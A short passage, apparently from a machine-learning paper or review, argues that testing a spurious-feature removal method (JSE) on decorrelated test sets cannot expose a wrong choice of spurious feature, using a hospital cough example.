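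The evaluation cannot reveal a bad choice of spurious feature, because the two labels are uncorrelated in the test sets. Suppose a hospital declared coughing spurious for lung illness and tested JSE on patients chosen so that the ill and the healthy coughed equally often. Removing the cough feature would probably improve the score on those patients, but the model would then lack a useful symptom for diagnosing ordinary patients.
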